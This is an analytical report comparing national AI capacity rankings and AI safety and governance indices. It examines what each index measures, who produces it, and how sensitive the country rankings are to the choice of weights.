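Stanford's framework includes responsible AI mainly as a means to further growth, although an index of vibrancy, or activity, need not measure safety. Fattorini and colleagues reason that responsible practices can lead to public acceptance, and that this trust can then encourage regulation and markets more favourable to AI. They may well be right, but on this reasoning a country gets no credit for a safety measure that slows deployment, even if the delay prevents serious harm.

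### The 2025 edition

Responsible AI is still a pillar in the smaller edition of November 2025. The other six are research and development, economy, talent, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure, according to *Stanford’s Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, an article on the Indian exam-preparation site AffairsCloud. Neither this article nor AI Spectrum India gives the new weights, so it is unclear whether responsible AI counts for more or less than in 2024.

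The responsible AI pillar also seems to add little information about the leading countries. AffairsCloud reports that the United States ranks first and China second on all seven pillars. If so, no choice of pillar weights could reverse their order. Both countries probably lead in everything from investment to responsible AI because of their size, as one would expect if the responsible AI pillar still counts papers. It is less clear how China came second for policy and governance, and all these rankings come from a single secondary source.

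AffairsCloud's single use of the name "Public Opinion & Adoption" for the public opinion pillar is weak evidence that Stanford now measures deployment. Elsewhere the same article calls the pillar public opinion, as do the news reports.

India's result suggests that governance may matter little for a country's rank. According to Daily Excelsior, India dropped five places on policy and governance in the same year it rose to third overall. This is an example of compensation, where strength on some pillars offsets weakness on others. The drop does not show that India became less able to manage AI risk, because a country can fall on this pillar when other legislatures pass more AI laws.

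### The Chinese, Tortoise and IMF indices

刘 lists five dimensions in China's Global AI Innovation Index: foundational support, resources and environment, scientific research and development, industry and applications, and international cooperation and exchange. The index covers deployment, at least under industry and applications, but safety has no dimension of its own. The indicators 刘 mentions mostly concern scale, such as the number of influential models, the stock of AI computing power and the amount of venture capital. The United Kingdom gained almost 35 points on the venture capital indicator in one year after a large rise in investment.

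When it announced the 2026 results, the publisher warned that advanced models were increasing the risk of harm and that cyberattacks using AI had risen by 89 per cent in 2025. It also noted that China had led or joined the drafting of more than a quarter of AI-related international standards in the past three years. Work on standards could earn points under international cooperation, but none of the five dimensions obviously covers a country's ability to stop such cyberattacks.

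The three parts of the implementation pillar in Tortoise's index are mostly things a country needs before it can use AI widely, such as talent and infrastructure, rather than measures of deployment itself. Rules for AI might fall under the operating environment or government strategy, but none of the sub-pillars is devoted to safety. A government could score well on strategy by planning and funding AI without preparing for harm from it.

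The IMF's index measures the conditions for adopting AI, not adoption itself. Fattorini and colleagues, in their review of other indices, describe it as covering the adoption of AI by industry, but the general measures that Puerta Pereira lists do not support this. The closest the index comes to safety is its measures of general government quality, such as government effectiveness. An effective government is more likely to enforce whatever AI rules it has, but two equally effective governments get the same score on such a measure even if only one of them has any AI rules.

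### Oxford Insights' six pillars

Oxford Insights has changed its index more than the others to account for harm. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) explain that good outcomes from AI are not inevitable, and that its problems grow larger and more severe as it becomes more capable and widely used. They therefore treat reducing harm as part of a government's readiness. The 2025 index has six pillars, divided into 14 dimensions.

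| Pillar | What it covers | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | A national vision for AI, resources to carry it out, and international cooperation | Planning |
| Governance | Principles that protect rights and society, public sector practice, and an environment for complying with regulation | Partly safety capacity |
| AI infrastructure | Computing power, technical infrastructure and data | Scale |
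| Public sector adoption | Testing AI in government, expanding what works, and online public services | Deployment |
| Development and diffusion | The AI industry, skilled people, and the use of AI in business, research and civil society | Scale and deployment |
| Resilience | Managing social, economic and environmental strains, and preparing for risks to national safety and security | Partly safety capacity |

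If Oxford Insights weights its six pillars equally, as it did its three pillars in 2024, adoption and diffusion together make up a third of the score, and so do governance and resilience. The index would then give deployment and safety equal weight, at least on paper.

The balance is less even when the contents of the pillars are compared with the definition of safety capacity. Within governance, regulatory compliance comes closest to that definition because it concerns how rules take effect. The promotion of principles is further away, since a government can publish principles it has no means of enforcing. Iida and colleagues deliberately leave room for different approaches, accepting that some governments will use soft law, meaning voluntary codes and guidance, where others pass binding laws. This is fair to countries with different legal traditions, but only binding law gives a regulator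 the power to demand information or stop a product.

Resilience also mixes safety with other abilities. Monitoring new risks to national safety and security is fully a safety capacity. Helping workers through economic change is a valuable but different skill, and a country could do it well without being able to test a single AI system. Jamaica ranks 52nd for resilience and 99th overall. In their account of the region, Iida and colleagues mention Jamaica's new AI strategy, its task force and its plans to prepare workers for AI, but no body that tests AI systems. They do not break down its resilience score, so it is unclear how much of it comes from safety.

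The deployment pillars are also imperfect measures of deployment. The public sector adoption score relies partly on a country's online government services, which may not use AI. Technology diffusion, a dimension of the development and diffusion pillar, includes AI research as well as local businesses' use of AI. Even so, Oxford Insights comes closer to measuring deployment than Stanford, which has no direct measure of it.

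North America's scores raise the most doubt about whether the governance pillar measures control over AI. The region, here the United States and Canada, has the highest regional average on all six pillars, including governance and resilience. Yet Iida and colleagues report that Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act stalled when Parliament dissolved at the start of 2025. They also quote an assessment that US policy now emphasizes ethical safeguards less than competitiveness. One state, California, did pass a law in September 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to monitor risks and be transparent about them, with fines of up to $1 million.

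Western Europe comes second on every pillar, even though the European Union has a binding AI law, the AI Act, whose provisions began to take effect in 2025. The comparison with North America is not entirely fair, because it sets the average of two rich countries against that of many, some of them small. North America may also have real advantages in governance from strong institutions, voluntary standards and existing laws. But if binding AI law counted heavily, Western Europe should have had a good chance of leading at least the governance pillar.

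Scale and deployment also do more than safety to separate the two leading regions, North America and Western Europe. North America's overall average is 81.51 and Western Europe's is 64.42, a difference of 17 points. The difference is 26 points on development and diffusion and, according to Iida and colleagues, largest on infrastructure. If the pillars have equal weights, the average gap on the other four, which include governance and resilience, is at most about 13 points.

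The order of the pillars in Oxford Insights' reasoning also favours adoption. Iida and colleagues describe governance and infrastructure as enabling a government to support adoption and diffusion, while resilience helps society manage the results. One of their report's six main conclusions about the year concerns regulation, mostly how long global rules are taking. Others praise governments for putting AI strategies into practice and for acting as catalysts for the industry.

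Oxford Insights' business may influence this emphasis. The company advises governments on strategy, delivery and evaluation, and its chief executive writes in the report that it has supported many of the governments exploring AI. It therefore has a commercial interest in governments using more AI. It also has an interest in their using it well, since a public failure would embarrass both client and adviser, and its website offers a separate self-assessment for trustworthy AI. Nothing in the published reasoning suggests that commercial interests determined any score, but they could still affect which subjects the company chooses to measure in detail.

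## Which countries lead when safety itself is ranked?

Five recent rankings of AI safety and governance disagree about which country leads. The United States comes first in two, China in one and Norway in one, and the fifth puts six countries together in a top tier.

One team in Beijing produces two of the five indexes. Its leader, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), published in February 2025, scored 40 countries on their readiness for harm from AI. The *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), published that July, ranked 40 countries on AI governance more broadly. A national science programme and Beijing's science and technology commission funded both indexes.

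The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI. The second edition came out in 2026 and uses evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, according to the center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Its funders include Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an independent research group, has published its AI and Democratic Values Index every year since 2021, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). Slides by CAIDP's director, Rotenberg (2026), *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, include results from the 2026 edition. The newest of the five indexes is the *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative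 Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai.

| Index | Latest edition | Countries | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index for AI Safety | February 2025 | 40 | United States 76.0, United Kingdom 74.6, China 72.7 |
| AGILE Index | July 2025 | 40 | China, then the United States |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 2026 | 135 | Norway 74.66, Italy 72.71, Ireland 71.39 |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | 2026 | 90 | Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and United Kingdom, in one tier |
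| Global AI Governance Index (Fudan) | July 2026 | 40 | United States 77.5, China 71.4, France 57.6 |

### What each index counts

The *Global Index for AI Safety* comes closest to measuring safety capacity. Its six pillars cover cybersecurity and AI incidents, safety institutes, laws and technical guidance, safety papers and patents, international participation, and preparation for AI that threatens humanity's survival. Eight countries score above 50. Scores drop from 40.2 for the Netherlands in 12th place to 27.9 for Argentina in 13th, and the last 28 countries are within 12.1 points of one another. The index separates a leading group from the rest, but the order among the rest means little.

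The AGILE Index is based on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development. Its 43 indicators cover four pillars: AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments such as strategies and laws, and the effectiveness of governance. The first pillar includes research, infrastructure and industry, so the index partly ranks countries by AI capacity. Zeng and colleagues also classify countries by comparing their scores on the pillars. France, South Korea and Canada are "Governance Overachievers" because their governance is ahead of their research, while Ireland, Israel and New Zealand are "Governance Shortfallers".

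For the Global Index on Responsible AI, one local expert in each country gathered evidence on government policy, the work of civil society and the general conditions for responsible AI. Trust and safety is one of five subjects, alongside public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, and labour and skills, so the index mostly measures the protection of human rights. Scores average 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. The Netherlands led the first edition (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024) but is fifth in the second. The second edition separates the existence of a policy from its implementation more strictly, which may explain part of that fall.

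CAIDP rates countries on 12 metrics and sorts them into five tiers. Seven of the metrics assess whether a country has endorsed or carried out international texts, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. A country that shuts civil society out of AI policy cannot reach the top tier, however well it does on the other metrics.

Fudan's index gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. France leads on responsibility, the only one of the four that directly concerns safety, with 79.7 points, followed by China with 78.0 and the United States with 77.2.

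### Stanford's top ten in the safety rankings

The ten leaders in Stanford's 2025 edition fare very differently once safety or rights is the subject.

| Country | Stanford, 2025 edition | Global Index for AI Safety | Global Index on Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 21 to 34 |
| China | 2 | 3 | 41 to 47 |
| India | 3 | 15 | – |
| South Korea | 4 | 4 | 24 to 37 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 2 | 7 |
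| Singapore | 6 | 6 | 40 to 46 |
| Spain | 7 | 25 | 12 |
| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 19 | – |
| Japan | 9 | 5 | 18 to 31 |
| Canada | 10 | 7 | 19 to 32 |

The ranges in the last column are deduced. The centre's press release names the first 15 countries and gives scores for the leaders of each region. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* puts Nigeria 38th, and Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* puts Jordan 49th. China's 43.58 points place it between Nigeria and Jordan, behind New Zealand and Singapore and ahead of Egypt.

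The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada rank three or four places higher on the *Global Index for AI Safety* than in Stanford's ranking. India, Spain and the United Arab Emirates drop out of the top ten, and France, Germany and Australia replace them. Of Stanford's top three, India falls the furthest, from third to 15th. It has no entry in the index's lists of safety institutes, laws and technical frameworks, and its large volume of research and software projects adds little to its score.

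The Global Index on Responsible AI differs more from the capacity rankings. Eleven of its first 15 countries are members of the European Union, including Slovenia, Latvia and Bulgaria, which no capacity ranking puts near the top. The United States is 21st at best, and China, Singapore and South Korea all score below 50. CAIDP's top and bottom tiers are similar. The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada are in Tier I, the United States is in Tier III, and China and India are in Tier IV.

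Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same countries agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. The correlation between Stanford's ranking and the *Global Index for AI Safety* is 0.58 for Stanford's top ten. With only ten countries, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 8 per cent of the time. The correlation between Stanford's ranking and the Global Index on Responsible AI is −0.45 for the eight countries in the table with known positions, which is even weaker evidence. Both samples contain only countries that rank highly in Stanford's index. A fuller comparison would probably show more agreement, since countries with little AI activity often have little AI governance too.

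The two indices that focus on safety and responsibility also disagree. For the 19 countries whose order is known in both, the correlation is −0.40. Norway is first for responsible AI and 28th for safety, Ireland is third and 29th, and China is third for safety and no better than 41st for responsible AI. The correlation overstates the disagreement because the sample draws on a press release that names regional leaders in responsible AI, so it includes middling Asian countries but omits middling European ones. It also omits countries such as Peru and South Africa, which do poorly on the safety index and are not among their regions' leaders on responsible AI. But the differences for Norway and China are too large for the sample to explain, and the two indices measure different qualities.

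### Activity and results

Most indicators in these indices record whether a government did something, such as pass a law, open an institute or send a delegation, not whether anyone was safer as a result. This is easy to see in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, whose appendix names the institutes and laws that earned points.

The index lists a national safety institution for nine of the 40 countries. Argentina's is the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, for which the index cites a government announcement about new tools against cybercrime. Using AI to fight crime is different from testing AI systems for danger. Argentina joined none of the ten international activities the index tracks and has no entry for laws or technical frameworks, so its 13th place, ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland, probably depends on this unit.

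Zeng's team acknowledges that most of the laws concern cybersecurity and information security, and that laws aimed specifically at AI safety are scarce. China earns credit for its Cybersecurity Law, the United Kingdom for its Online Safety Act, and the United States for a 2015–16 Senate bill on cybersecurity, one of several bills on the list. The European Union's AI Act is missing, perhaps because the indicator covers only national laws. France and the Netherlands have no law on the list, though the Act binds both. The Act's absence may explain part of the gap between Europe's results on the safety index and the responsible AI index.

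The measure of international participation has a similar weakness, because a country earns the same credit for signing a declaration whether or not it changes anything afterwards. The ten activities counted include the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, two statements on military AI, a public statement on AI risk and three meetings of scientists. The United States took part in all ten and China in seven, but China's government joined only two of the five that concern governments, the same number as Chile and Saudi Arabia.

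China published 9,521 AI safety papers and the United States 9,319, together more than half of the total for the 40 countries. The keyword search behind these counts covered privacy, bias and reliability as well as alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Singapore has the highest share of safety papers in its AI research, at 9.1 per cent. Neither the paper counts nor Singapore's share shows whether companies used any of the findings.

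The pillar on existential risk has the strangest incentive, because a country could gain points by attracting a developer that takes large risks and gets only a D for its planning. Government planning makes up 60 per cent of the pillar, and no government has earned any points for it. Company planning makes up the other 40 per cent, and its scores come from the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, gave six AI developers in 2024. Anthropic received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, OpenAI a D−, and Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI an F. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and China are home to a graded company. A country without one appears to score nothing, although it may have no company capable of building such a dangerous system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) now grades France's Mistral as well, so an updated pillar could give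 France points for having a company that might build one.

The AGILE Index's effectiveness pillar contains little about harm. The indicators Zeng and colleagues discuss there include public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, the openness of models and datasets, and the number of papers on AI governance. Poorer countries average 46 points on this pillar and rich ones 43, partly because people in poorer countries are more optimistic about AI. People may be optimistic because their country has good rules or because they have not yet encountered the problems.

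The Global Index on Responsible AI goes furthest beyond measuring activity. It found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of the cases where a country had an active policy, and in 45 per cent of those in the Global South. It also found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries. Of 215 recent AI-related frameworks, 164 were non-binding. These findings are much more informative than a list of laws, but the evidence of implementation consists of things like budgets, oversight bodies and consultations, and an oversight body with a budget can still fail to stop a harmful system.

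CAIDP's results show that an index can give countries generous credit for plans. Rotenberg lists Canada's stalled Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among the strengths that put the country in Tier I. He explains that the rating also reflects other strengths, such as Canada's privacy law and rules for automated decisions in government.

### Incident counts

The *Global Index for AI Safety* and Fudan's index both count harmful incidents as a measure of results, and more incidents lower a country's score. Both take their counts from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents in news reports.

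A count of this kind depends on how much harm occurs, how much of it journalists and officials discover, and how much reaches the sources that the monitor reads. Suppose that country A has 100 harmful incidents and the press reports 60, while country B has 200 and the press reports 10. A has half as many incidents as B but six times as many recorded ones, so it gets the lower score. A government that required companies to report failures would lower its country's score, although reporting incidents is part of safety capacity.

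Incident counts depend heavily on how the data are collected. The OECD's monitor recorded 7,979 incidents in the first ten months of 2024, while the AI Incident Database recorded 233 for the whole of that year and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD's count rose from 366 in 2022 to 3,902 in 2023, but this increase is hard to interpret because both the use of AI and the number of journalists writing about it grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

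Zeng's team fairly describes a low score on the AGILE Index's governance environment pillar as a sign of more exposed problems and more pressure on government. But in the total score, that exposure counts against a country in the same way as having no safety institute. Poorer countries average 72 points on the pillar and rich ones 71, which Zeng's team attributes partly to poorer countries' lower exposure to AI risk. Thinner news coverage would also raise a country's score.

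Incidents make up 4.2 per cent of the total weight in Fudan's index, because they are one of three indicators in one of two groups within one of four dimensions (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/4). The index uses the total number of incidents, without adjusting for population or the number of AI users. It takes the logarithm of that number first, which reduces the penalty for countries with very high counts.

### Does it matter who makes the index?

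Chinese institutions rank China much higher on governance than others do. In the 2024 AGILE Index of 14 countries, China came second with 68.5 points, behind the United States with just over 70, according to *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, a repost of a China Daily report. China came first in the 2025 AGILE Index, and it ranks third in the *Global Index for AI Safety* and second in Fudan's index. In contrast, CAIDP places China in the second-lowest of five tiers, and the Global Index on Responsible AI ranks it outside the top 40.

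Zeng's position is a reason to examine his team's scores closely. He sits on China's national committee for the governance of new-generation AI, so he helps to shape the policies that his team scores. He has also served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) includes the AGILE Index among measures that can help to build trust in AI. His team does not always favour China, as its safety index places China behind the United States and the United Kingdom and counts an F grade for the only Chinese company graded.

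The reversal at the top of the AGILE Index depended on a judgement about policy. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient trend in AI legislation, citing the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety. CAIDP downgraded the United States partly for the same repeal, so this criticism does not come only from Beijing. They attribute China's rise to "more consistent and stable AI governance policies", which is more debatable because a consistent policy can still protect people poorly. The two countries were only about two points apart in 2024, so one or two scores of this kind could have changed their order. The repeal also came in January 2025, although the team describes its data as updated through 2024.

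The AGILE report has appendices on its indicators, sources and method, and its website offers supporting data. Readers can use these to check the inputs, but to test the judgement that mattered most, they would have to score American and Chinese legislation themselves. The *Global Index for AI Safety* lists its sources, institutes and laws but does not state the weights of its six pillars, so nobody can recompute the totals from the report alone. Readers can still use the lists to find mistakes. For example, the main text counts New Zealand among nine countries that have both a safety law and a technical framework, but the appendix shows no law for New Zealand and shows both for Singapore.

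Fudan's index is more transparent about its arithmetic than either of the other two, and more openly partisan. The Fudan team lists all 37 indicators with their sources and formulas, and gives everything equal weight at each level. It fills gaps with estimates, so reproducing the scores in full would also require the team's data. The team writes that its framework closely matches the ideas on global AI governance that China promotes, and it criticises existing indices for reflecting the outlook of rich countries. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) reports that the central and Shanghai governments back the centre.

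The choice of indicators affects the ranking. Fudan's team counts open models, renewable energy capacity, and loans and grants for digital infrastructure in the Global South, and China comes first on all three. On responsibility, China leads the United States by 0.8 points. Leadership of multilateral initiatives for the Global South makes up an eighth of that dimension, and China ranks first on it. A lead of 6.4 points out of 100 over the United States on that indicator would account for the whole gap. These are defensible things to value, and readers who disagree can see which indicators to dispute.

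Indices from outside China also reflect their makers' values. CAIDP helped draft the Council of Europe's AI treaty and campaigned for it, and one of its 12 metrics is whether a country has endorsed that treaty. Its 2026 report has 1,739 pages and 8,546 citations, so readers can check individual ratings. Some metrics still require judgement, such as whether a country has implemented the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and so does deciding what counts as national policy. The United States' middling place may be due to state laws, according to *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026).

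The Global Index on Responsible AI makes the work of civil society one of its three pillars, which puts states that restrict independent groups at a disadvantage. Its results show little sign of favouring its funders or home country. Canada, a funder, is 19th at best, and South Africa, where the centre that produces the index is based, is not among the six African countries that score above the world average. The centre publishes country-level data and its methodology online. However, the index relies on a single expert per country, which makes consistency hard to guarantee because two experts may judge similar evidence differently.

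Stanford's team ranks its own country, the United States, first, using published weights that it chose. This result is hard to attribute to national bias, because the Chinese Global AI Innovation Index and Fudan's index also put the United States first. A ranking deserves more trust when institutions from rival countries agree on it than when only the favored country's own institutions report it. Institutions outside China also place it near the top for AI activity, but only Chinese institutions place it near the top for governance.

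## How much does the order depend on the weights?

The United States and China would keep the first two places in the AI activity rankings under almost any reasonable weights, but most countries below them would change rank. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) reweighted Tortoise's 2023 index in several ways and found that moving 1% of the total weight from one pillar to another makes Canada and South Korea swap places. Weights therefore need a good justification, but index builders choose them in very different ways.

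### How builders choose weights

The simplest choice is to weight everything equally, as the IMF does with its four dimensions, but the result still depends on whether the equal weights apply to indicators or to pillars. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* gives equal weight to 166 indicators. The environment makes up 34 per cent of the score simply because 57 of the indicators concern it. Weighting the pillars equally would fix this, but would give more weight to each indicator in a small pillar, as it did in Oxford Insights' 2024 edition.

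Other builders ask experts to set the weights. In budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 tokens among the indicators, giving more to the more important ones. Stanford takes the median of four team members' choices, which stops one extreme opinion from moving the result, but four colleagues on one project probably share many assumptions.

Tortoise bases its weights largely on how complete the data are. When few countries have figures for an indicator, it fills the gaps with estimates and lowers the indicator's weight, which limits the damage from bad estimates. However, completeness depends on how easy something is to count, which is a poor guide to how much it matters for a country's AI capacity. According to Campello and colleagues, Tortoise acknowledges that its weights are partly subjective.

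Statistical methods take the weights from the data. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the countries' totals as widely as possible, so it can give very little weight to an essential indicator if most countries score alike on it. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that such weights do not reflect what the index is supposed to value. They add that the builders of the Product Market Regulation Index, which compares countries' business regulation, replaced the method with a simpler one.

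According to Saisana and Philippas (2012), who audited the 2012 edition of the Global Innovation Index in *Statistical Tests on the Global Innovation Index*, its builders chose the weights so that the indicators in each group would contribute about equally to the group's score, not to express importance.

In *Step 5*, from the European Commission's training slides, Kovacic warns that no weighting method suits every index. Kovacic also distinguishes between weights as the relative importance of pillars and weights as the rates at which one pillar can compensate for another. Most experts who set weights by dividing tokens among pillars have importance in mind, but a weighted sum uses their answers as rates of compensation.

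### Why a weight does not measure importance

In Tortoise's 2023 index, research had a weight of 0.26 and government strategy 0.04, so one point on research offset 6.5 points on government strategy. These weights do not measure each pillar's effective importance, which is how much it contributes to the differences between countries.

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, giving each a third of the weight. If the three scores are unrelated, but publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, publications account for 78 per cent of the variation in the totals, and teaching and administration for 11 per cent each. (The paper prints 1.6 per cent for these two, but its formula gives 11.) When staff differ little in teaching, they cannot gain or lose much by it, whatever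 its weight.

Suppose instead that all three scores vary equally, but good teachers also tend to be good administrators, with a correlation of 0.7. Publications then account for 23 per cent of the variation in the totals, and teaching and administration for 66 per cent each. The last two percentages overlap because the teaching and administration scores contain much of the same information. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although the dean gave them the same weight.

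Paruolo and colleagues measure a pillar's effective importance in real indices with the correlation ratio, the share by which the variance of the totals would fall, on average, if that pillar were held fixed. When a pillar's relation to the total is linear, the ratio is the square of their correlation.

They found that an indicator's weight often differs widely from its effective importance. In the 2009 Human Development Index, income had a weight of 33 per cent and school enrolment 11 per cent, but both had a correlation ratio of about 0.8. The four indicators correlated so strongly that each gave roughly the same country order, and they call the weights "little more than cosmetic". But in the 2010 edition, three equally weighted pillars had nearly equal effective importance.

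Giving a component more weight does not always give it proportionately more influence. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) examined the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. The index's builders considered reporting practices twice as important as each of the other three components, so they gave that component a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. Reporting practices had only 30 per cent of the total influence, while the safeguards component, with half the weight, had 28 per cent.

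Becker and colleagues then searched for weights that would give reporting twice the influence of each other component. The only exact solution gave safeguards a weight of −0.46, so a country would lose points for having good safeguards. When they ruled out negative weights, the best solution put almost all the weight on reporting and still did not reach the target. Paruolo and colleagues had the same problem with four of the five indices on which they tried this. If two pillars correlate strongly, no sensible weights can give them very different influence.

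Changing the weights can change a ranking substantially. The Good Country Index, which scores countries on what they contribute to the rest of the world, weights its seven components equally, at 14 per cent each. But culture had 24 per cent of the influence on the result, and international peace and security had less than 2 per cent. When Becker and colleagues adjusted the weights to make the components' influence more equal, Ireland fell from first place to 21st and Sudan rose 86 places out of 125. They do not claim the new ranking is the correct one, since equal influence is only one possible aim.

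### Tortoise's weights and their effect

Tortoise's seven sub-pillars (called pillars here) also correlate strongly. The table gives their 2023 weights, which Campello and colleagues list. The last column estimates each pillar's effective importance from the correlations they report. It assumes that scores vary equally widely on all seven pillars, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

| Pillar | Weight, 2023 | Correlation with research | Estimated share of variation in the total that the pillar accounts for alone |
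|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.26 | – | 92% |
| Commercial ventures | 0.24 | 0.86 | 83% |
| Talent | 0.15 | 0.76 | 65% |
| Development | 0.14 | 0.85 | 81% |
| Infrastructure | 0.11 | 0.62 | 49% |
| Operating environment | 0.06 | 0.33 | 21% |
| Government strategy | 0.04 | 0.38 | 22% |

Research, commercial ventures and development together carry 64 per cent of the weight. The correlations between them range from 0.83 to 0.86, so countries that do well on one usually do well on the others. As a result, development has almost the same effective importance as commercial ventures, although its weight is only a little over half as large. Under the same assumption, totals calculated without development would correlate at 0.996 with the original ones. Tortoise's choice of 0.14 for development therefore has very little effect on the overall pattern of scores, though it can still determine the order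 of two countries with nearly equal totals.

The government strategy and operating environment pillars are more independent of the rest, so their weights matter more than their size suggests. Raising those weights would add information to the total that the three large pillars do not contain. These two pillars also depend most directly on what governments do.

Because the United States and China are so far ahead of the other 60 countries, these correlations may overstate how closely the pillars agree among them.

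### What happens under random weights

Campello and colleagues wanted to know which positions depend on Tortoise's particular weights. They used stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), a technique for decisions in which nobody can agree on the weights. It works as follows:

1. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the seven pillars and uses these numbers as weights.
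2. It calculates every country's total with these weights and ranks the countries.
3. It repeats both steps many times with new random weights.
4. It counts how often each country finished in each position. A country that came fourth in 30 per cent of the runs has a 30 per cent "acceptability" for fourth place.
5. For each pair of countries, it also counts how often one finished ahead of the other.

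The researchers then turned these counts into a single consensus ranking by pairwise majority, known as the Condorcet method. If Germany finishes ahead of Canada in more than half of the runs, Germany goes above Canada. This method can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers resolved cycles with a standard rule, the Schulze method.

The first run of the analysis used fully random weights. The second kept Tortoise's order of importance, with research always weighted most heavily, then commercial ventures, and so on down to government strategy.

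| Position | Tortoise, 2023 | Consensus under random weights | Consensus under random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China | China |
| 3 | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| 4 | United Kingdom | South Korea | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Canada | Germany | Israel |
| 6 | South Korea | Canada | Switzerland |
| 7 | Israel | United Kingdom | Canada |
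| 8 | Germany | Finland | Germany |
| 9 | Switzerland | Japan | South Korea |
| 10 | Finland | Netherlands | Netherlands |

Under random weights, the first three places do not change, but the United Kingdom falls from fourth to seventh, and Israel and Switzerland drop out of the top ten. Random weights average about 14 per cent for each pillar, which nearly halves Tortoise's weight for research and more than triples its weight for government strategy. The United Kingdom's fall suggests that its fourth place depends on the heavy weights for research and commercial ventures, so a reader who agrees with those weights has no reason to rank it lower.

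The United Kingdom stays fourth when the weights are kept in Tortoise's order of size, but this is a much milder test. If the weights come from sorting seven random numbers, they average roughly 26, 22, 18, 14, 10, 7 and 3 per cent. Tortoise's own weights are 26, 24, 15, 14, 11, 6 and 4 per cent, so the second analysis varies the weights around values very close to the original.

Between fifth and ninth place, Canada drops two places, South Korea drops three, Israel rises two and Switzerland rises three, although the average weights have hardly changed. The five countries in this range must have had very similar totals.

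The exchange between Canada and South Korea confirms this. Campello and colleagues raised the weight of infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowered that of the operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05. The change in the gap between two countries is:

change in gap = 0.01 × (South Korea's lead on infrastructure − South Korea's lead on operating environment)

Even if South Korea had been 50 points ahead of Canada on infrastructure and 50 points behind on the operating environment, the change in weights would have moved the gap between them by only one point. Canada's lead must therefore have been tiny, and ranking the two countries a whole place apart gives a false impression of precision.

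The same arithmetic applies to other rankings where scores are close. In Stanford's 2025 edition, Spain is 0.06 points behind Singapore. Moving 1% of the total weight from one pillar to another would put Spain ahead if its score relative to Singapore's were more than six points better on the second pillar than on the first. Differences of that size are common on scales of 0 to 100. Larger gaps are harder to reverse. China was 46 points behind the United States in Tortoise's 2024 edition, according to *The world's AI superpowers ranked* (Coughlin, 2025), and would need a very large shift in weights to catch up.

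### Discounting pillars that overlap

Campello and colleagues also tested the criticism that a weighted sum may count one strength twice if pillars such as research and commercial ventures largely contain the same information. To correct for this, they combined the scores with the Choquet integral, which takes account of how pillars interact.

In the version they used, each pair of overlapping pillars has a discount. Half of the discount is subtracted from each pillar's weight, and the full discount is added as a weight on the higher of the two scores. For example, if two pillars each have a weight of 0.5 and the discount is 0.4, each pillar's weight falls to 0.3 and the higher score gets an extra weight of 0.4. A country that scores 80 on both pillars gets 80 overall, the same as with an ordinary average. A country that scores 80 and 40 gets 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 = 68, compared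 with an ordinary average of 60. Being strong on both pillars still raises a country's score, but the second strength adds less than it would in an ordinary average.

The researchers calculated the discounts from the correlations in two ways. The first fits each discount as closely as possible to the pair's correlation. Research and commercial ventures got a discount of 0.194 this way, but infrastructure and development got none, although they correlate at 0.59. The second keeps every discount in the same proportion to its correlation, which the researchers consider fairer.

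With Tortoise's original weights, the proportional method changed the top ten very little. Canada and South Korea swapped places, and so did Israel and Germany. The other method moved South Korea up to fourth and the United Kingdom down to fifth, and replaced Finland with India in tenth place.

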